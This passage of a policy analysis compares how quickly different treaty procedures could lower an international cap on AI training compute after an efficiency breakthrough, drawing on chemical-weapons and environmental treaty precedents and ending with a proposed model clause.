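An outside observer could look for these signs:

| What to watch | Signs of too much power | Signs of weakness or capture |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions | They create duties that the treaty reserves for amendment | The cap stays the same despite large measured efficiency gains |
| Reasons | They are missing or cite aims outside the treaty | They repeatedly call for more study |
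| Emergency orders | The director-general reissues them as soon as they lapse | The director-general issues none after serious incidents |
| Inspections | They go beyond the places the treaty allows | They rarely reach powerful states or companies |
| Staff and money | The agency hires for tasks that states have not approved | Technical posts stay empty, or a few donors pay for key work |

A single sign, such as an unchanged cap, proves little. The cap may be unchanged because the agency is timid, because governments have rejected its proposals, or because training has not become more efficient. Observers can tell which only if the agency publishes its efficiency estimates, its proposals and the votes on them.

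## One revision taken through four procedures

The following case is invented. A treaty with 90 parties, 12 of which have large AI industries, caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. A university group in a country outside the treaty publishes a training method that gets as much out of 10²⁴ FLOP as developers used to get out of 10²⁵. The agency's staff reproduce the result and, on day 0, propose a cap of 10²³ FLOP, which would restore the original strictness.

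Ho's 2024 study credited the Transformer with a 7.2-fold gain, so a tenfold jump is plausible. But the staff's estimate would be rough, because they would have tested the method in small runs and some methods help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two innovations of that kind, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. The agency would have to train the sort of model it wanted to forbid to measure the gain at the cap.

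Even a short delay matters, because a company could finish training a model before the cap fell and still have it afterward. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Barnett puts the weights (the stored parameters) of the largest open models at about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive, and notes that a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or more to train.

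### The cap in the main text

Suppose the cap is in the main text and the treaty copies the CWC's rule for amending its articles. Staff can't propose an amendment, so a willing government submits one on day 0. By day 30, thirty parties must support considering it, and an amendment conference can meet on day 60 at the earliest. At least 46 parties must then vote yes and none may vote no, so one government whose companies wanted to use the new method could defeat the amendment.

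If no state votes no, the lower cap binds all 90 parties 30 days after the last state that voted yes has ratified it. There is no deadline for ratifying, and the old cap applies until the lower one takes effect. The Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications and still took about 800 days from adoption to entry into force, so day 860 is an optimistic date for the lower cap. At the pace of the 2005 amendment on nuclear material, the lower cap would take effect around day 4,000. Companies would probably have to comply as soon as it did, because many governments change their own laws before they ratify.

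Most treaties would handle the proposal in much the same way. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) surveyed 491 procedures in environmental agreements. Most gave every party a veto over adopting an amendment, and this had not changed significantly in decades.

### The cap in an annex

If the cap is in an annex and the treaty copies the CWC's procedure for changing annexes, a government still has to propose the cut. The council recommends it by day 90, and parties have until day 180 to object. If none does, the lower cap binds every party on day 360.

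One objection sends the proposal to the conference. If the case took as long as the Novichok listing, the lower cap would bind states on day 600. If the conference had just held its yearly session when the objection arrived, it could take until about day 725. The objector can delay the cut on its own, but defeating it requires more than a third of the votes cast. The old cap applies until the change takes effect.

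A supporter who wants the change sooner might gain by objecting to it. *Article XV Amendments*, the text of the CWC's rule, lets the conference replace the 180-day wait with a shorter one. If a supporter objected on day 91, a special session could meet by about day 121 and put the lower cap into force soon afterwards. But the change could lose the vote at that session, and if no one had objected, it might have passed without a vote.

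Companies may have longer to comply than their governments. When the Novichok listing took effect on 7 June 2020, India's rule took effect the same day, according to Enviliance's *India publishes notification to add toxic chemicals* (2020). The US government's list of changes to its chemical rules, *Amendments to the CWCR*, dates the American update to 7 January 2021, 214 days later. With the same 214-day delay, American companies would have to obey the lower cap from day 574 without an objection and from day 814 with one.

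### Fifteen seats and a majority vote

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, lets the director-general lower the cap to 10²³ FLOP on day 0 with a 30-day emergency order. The council could make the lower cap permanent by day 2, and no single government can delay the change. If eight members of a full council voted no, or six stayed away, the old cap would return on day 30.

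The draft requires no notice before the vote, so a government might have to decide overnight on a technical claim its own experts had not checked. A cautious government could reasonably vote no for that reason alone.

Even if the council refused, staff could still hold up some runs. Developers must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before starting it. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run is approved, but the agency can extend this period as often as it likes. It can also pause a whole class of runs if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. These powers would be useful while the council was deciding, but using them after it had rejected the cut would look like an attempt to get around the vote. Developers' governments could appeal to the council against excessive delays.

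A more basic problem is that the emergency order may expire before it applies to any company. India published its rule 155 days after the OPCW's notice, and met the June 2020 date only because the OPCW had given 180 days. The American update came 394 days after the notice. Both countries were dealing with a pandemic, and the chemicals had no commercial use, so officials would probably move faster for a dangerous AI method. But a 30-day order would do little unless national law already allowed officials to apply it immediately.

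### An American or Chinese refusal

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the director-general the same emergency power, so the cap again falls to 10²³ FLOP on day 0. If the United States and China both approve, it stays there. If either refuses, the old cap returns on day 30 and remains until both agree. If other advances doubled efficiency each year, the old cap would be 20 times as loose a year after the proposal as it was before the new method. If they improved efficiency tenfold each year, it would be 100 times as loose.

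But a refusal would have limited effect, because inspectors from both countries must approve every run above 10²² FLOP. If China wanted the lower cap and the United States refused it, Chinese inspectors could still reject each run above 10²³ FLOP, including those in American data centres. In practice, the stricter government could set the cap for declared runs. The United States might retaliate by rejecting Chinese runs, and the two countries could end up blocking nearly every run that needs approval.

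The list of approved training methods offers further protection, since it would not yet include the new one, but it doesn't apply to runs below 10²² FLOP. With the new method, a week's run on an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s would achieve what used to take 10²³ FLOP.

The proposed cut would not affect these small runs, so the staff should also propose lowering the monitoring threshold to 10²¹ FLOP or shrinking the permitted cluster. The same sixteen chips could reach 10²¹ FLOP in less than a day, so a lower threshold would be hard to enforce without a smaller cluster limit.

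### What each delay lets through

The table assumes that the lower cap eventually passes, except in the last row. For companies, it uses the Indian and American delays from 2020, counted from the date of notice.

| Procedure | Who can stop or delay the cut | Cap in the meantime | States bound | Companies bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Any party, by voting no. Any supporter, by not ratifying | 10²⁴ | Day 860 or later | About the same day |
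| CWC procedure, no objection | Any party can delay it by objecting | 10²⁴ | Day 360 | India day 360, US day 574 |
| CWC procedure, one objection | More than a third of votes cast can stop it | 10²⁴ | Day 600 | India day 600, US day 814 |
| Fifteen-seat draft | Eight members voting no, or six staying away | 10²³ | Day 0 | India day 155, US day 394 |
| US–China draft, both approve | Either country | 10²³ | Day 0 | India day 155, US day 394 |
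| US–China draft, one refuses | Either country | 10²³, then 10²⁴ from day 30 | Days 0 to 30 only | Probably never |

While the proposal is pending, ordinary progress continues alongside the new method. When the tenfold cut takes effect, it is therefore too small by a factor of rᴸ, where r is the factor by which efficiency improves each year and L is the delay in years. The low value of r is 2, because a cap that stopped training runs from growing might also slow efficiency gains. But Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. The high value is his best guess, 10.

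| Procedure | States bound, r = 2 | States bound, r = 10 | US companies bound, r = 2 | US companies bound, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | 5.1 | 230 | 5.1 | 230 |
| CWC procedure, no objection | 2.0 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 37 |
| CWC procedure, one objection | 3.1 | 44 | 4.7 | 170 |
| Either draft, if the cut survives | 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 12 |

With one objection and an r of 10, for example, the new cap is already 44 times as loose as the original when it starts to bind states. Just before then, the old cap is 440 times as loose as it was originally, because it also lets developers benefit fully from the new method. These figures may be somewhat too high, since estimates of r already include past jumps such as the Transformer.

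The two AI drafts bind states to a revision far sooner, but much of that advantage disappears if national law is slow to change. American companies would have to comply only 180 days sooner than they would under the CWC procedure if no state objected. In those 180 days, a company with 1,000 H100s could complete 15 more training runs at the old cap.

### A model clause

The clause below combines the better features of these procedures. It assumes that Annex A contains the training thresholds, Annex B describes the method for measuring efficiency, and Annex C lists parties with large AI industries.

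> 1. The Parties may revise the thresholds in Annex A under this Article without ratification. They may not use this Article to create a new kind of duty, change how operations are counted, or amend the Article itself.
>
> 2. A revision may lower a threshold only far enough to offset gains in training efficiency since the Parties last set it. The Scientific Board shall publish an estimate of those gains every month, using the method in Annex B.
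>
> 3. Any Party or the Director-General may propose a revision. The Director-General shall propose one within 14 days if the Board estimates that efficiency has doubled since the Parties last set the threshold.
>
> 4. The Conference shall vote within 60 days of a proposal, in special session if necessary. A revision passes with two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of those cast by Parties in Annex C and a majority of those cast by other Parties. The Conference may raise a threshold only if the Board has first found it safe to do so.
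>
> 5. A revision binds every Party 30 days after the vote. When a lower threshold takes effect, any training run that has reached it shall stop.
>
> 6. If delay would create a grave risk, the Director-General may lower a threshold immediately, within the limit in paragraph 2. The order lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council extends it by a majority of all its members. An extended order ends when the Conference rejects the revision or the revision takes effect, and in any case after 120 days. The Director-General may not repeat an order on the same evidence.
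>
> 7. No Party may exempt itself from a revision. A Party may object that a revision or order breaches this Article, and an independent panel shall rule within 60 days. Until it rules, a lower threshold applies and a higher one does not.
>
> 8. Before ratifying this Treaty, each Party shall give a national official the power and duty to apply revisions and orders to companies within seven days of publication.
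>
> 9. The Conference shall review Annex A every year. If it does not adopt a new figure, the current one remains in force.

The scope is as narrow as that of the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, so that parliaments know what they are delegating. The efficiency limit stops the agency from using a technical update to impose a lower tolerance for risk. The director-general can propose revisions because, after the Salisbury attack, it took 226 days for a government to propose one. The double majority keeps the parties with large AI industries and the other parties from outvoting each other.

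The 30-day wait gives governments time to prepare but leaves a company with 1,000 H100s time for only two or three last runs. The emergency order can cover both that wait and the time before the vote. Because the order expires and can't be repeated, the director-general can't make it permanent. The clause doesn't allow opt-outs because opt-outs can leave parties with very different duties. Bélanger and Morin report that under the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants, Australia had accepted none of 20 added substances, India eight and China 11.

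An outvoted state can seek a legal remedy from the panel, but this does not delay a stricter cap. The duty to empower a national official addresses the slowest step in the 2020 examples. If the yearly review meeting fails, the cap stays at the last agreed figure.

In the invented case, the director-general would lower the cap on day 0 and companies would have until day 7 to comply. The council would decide on an extension by day 30, the conference would vote by day 60, and the permanent cap would bind states by day 90. If the council refused the extension but the conference later approved the cut, the old cap would apply again from day 30 to day 90. The permanent cap would then be 1.2 times as loose as the original if r were 2, and 1.8 times if r were 10.

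The clause's weakest point is the vote, because the United States or China could lose it. Bélanger and Morin found that treaties between states of very unequal power are less likely to include amendment procedures, and that any procedures they include protect each state's consent more strongly. They infer that dominant states are reluctant to accept a treaty that others can amend without their assent. Their evidence comes from environmental agreements, and a great power would probably be even more reluctant where its military position was at stake. Negotiators might have to give both countries a veto to get them to join. A single veto could then bring back the old cap on day 30, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but this clause lacks that draft's inspectors, who could block individual runs.
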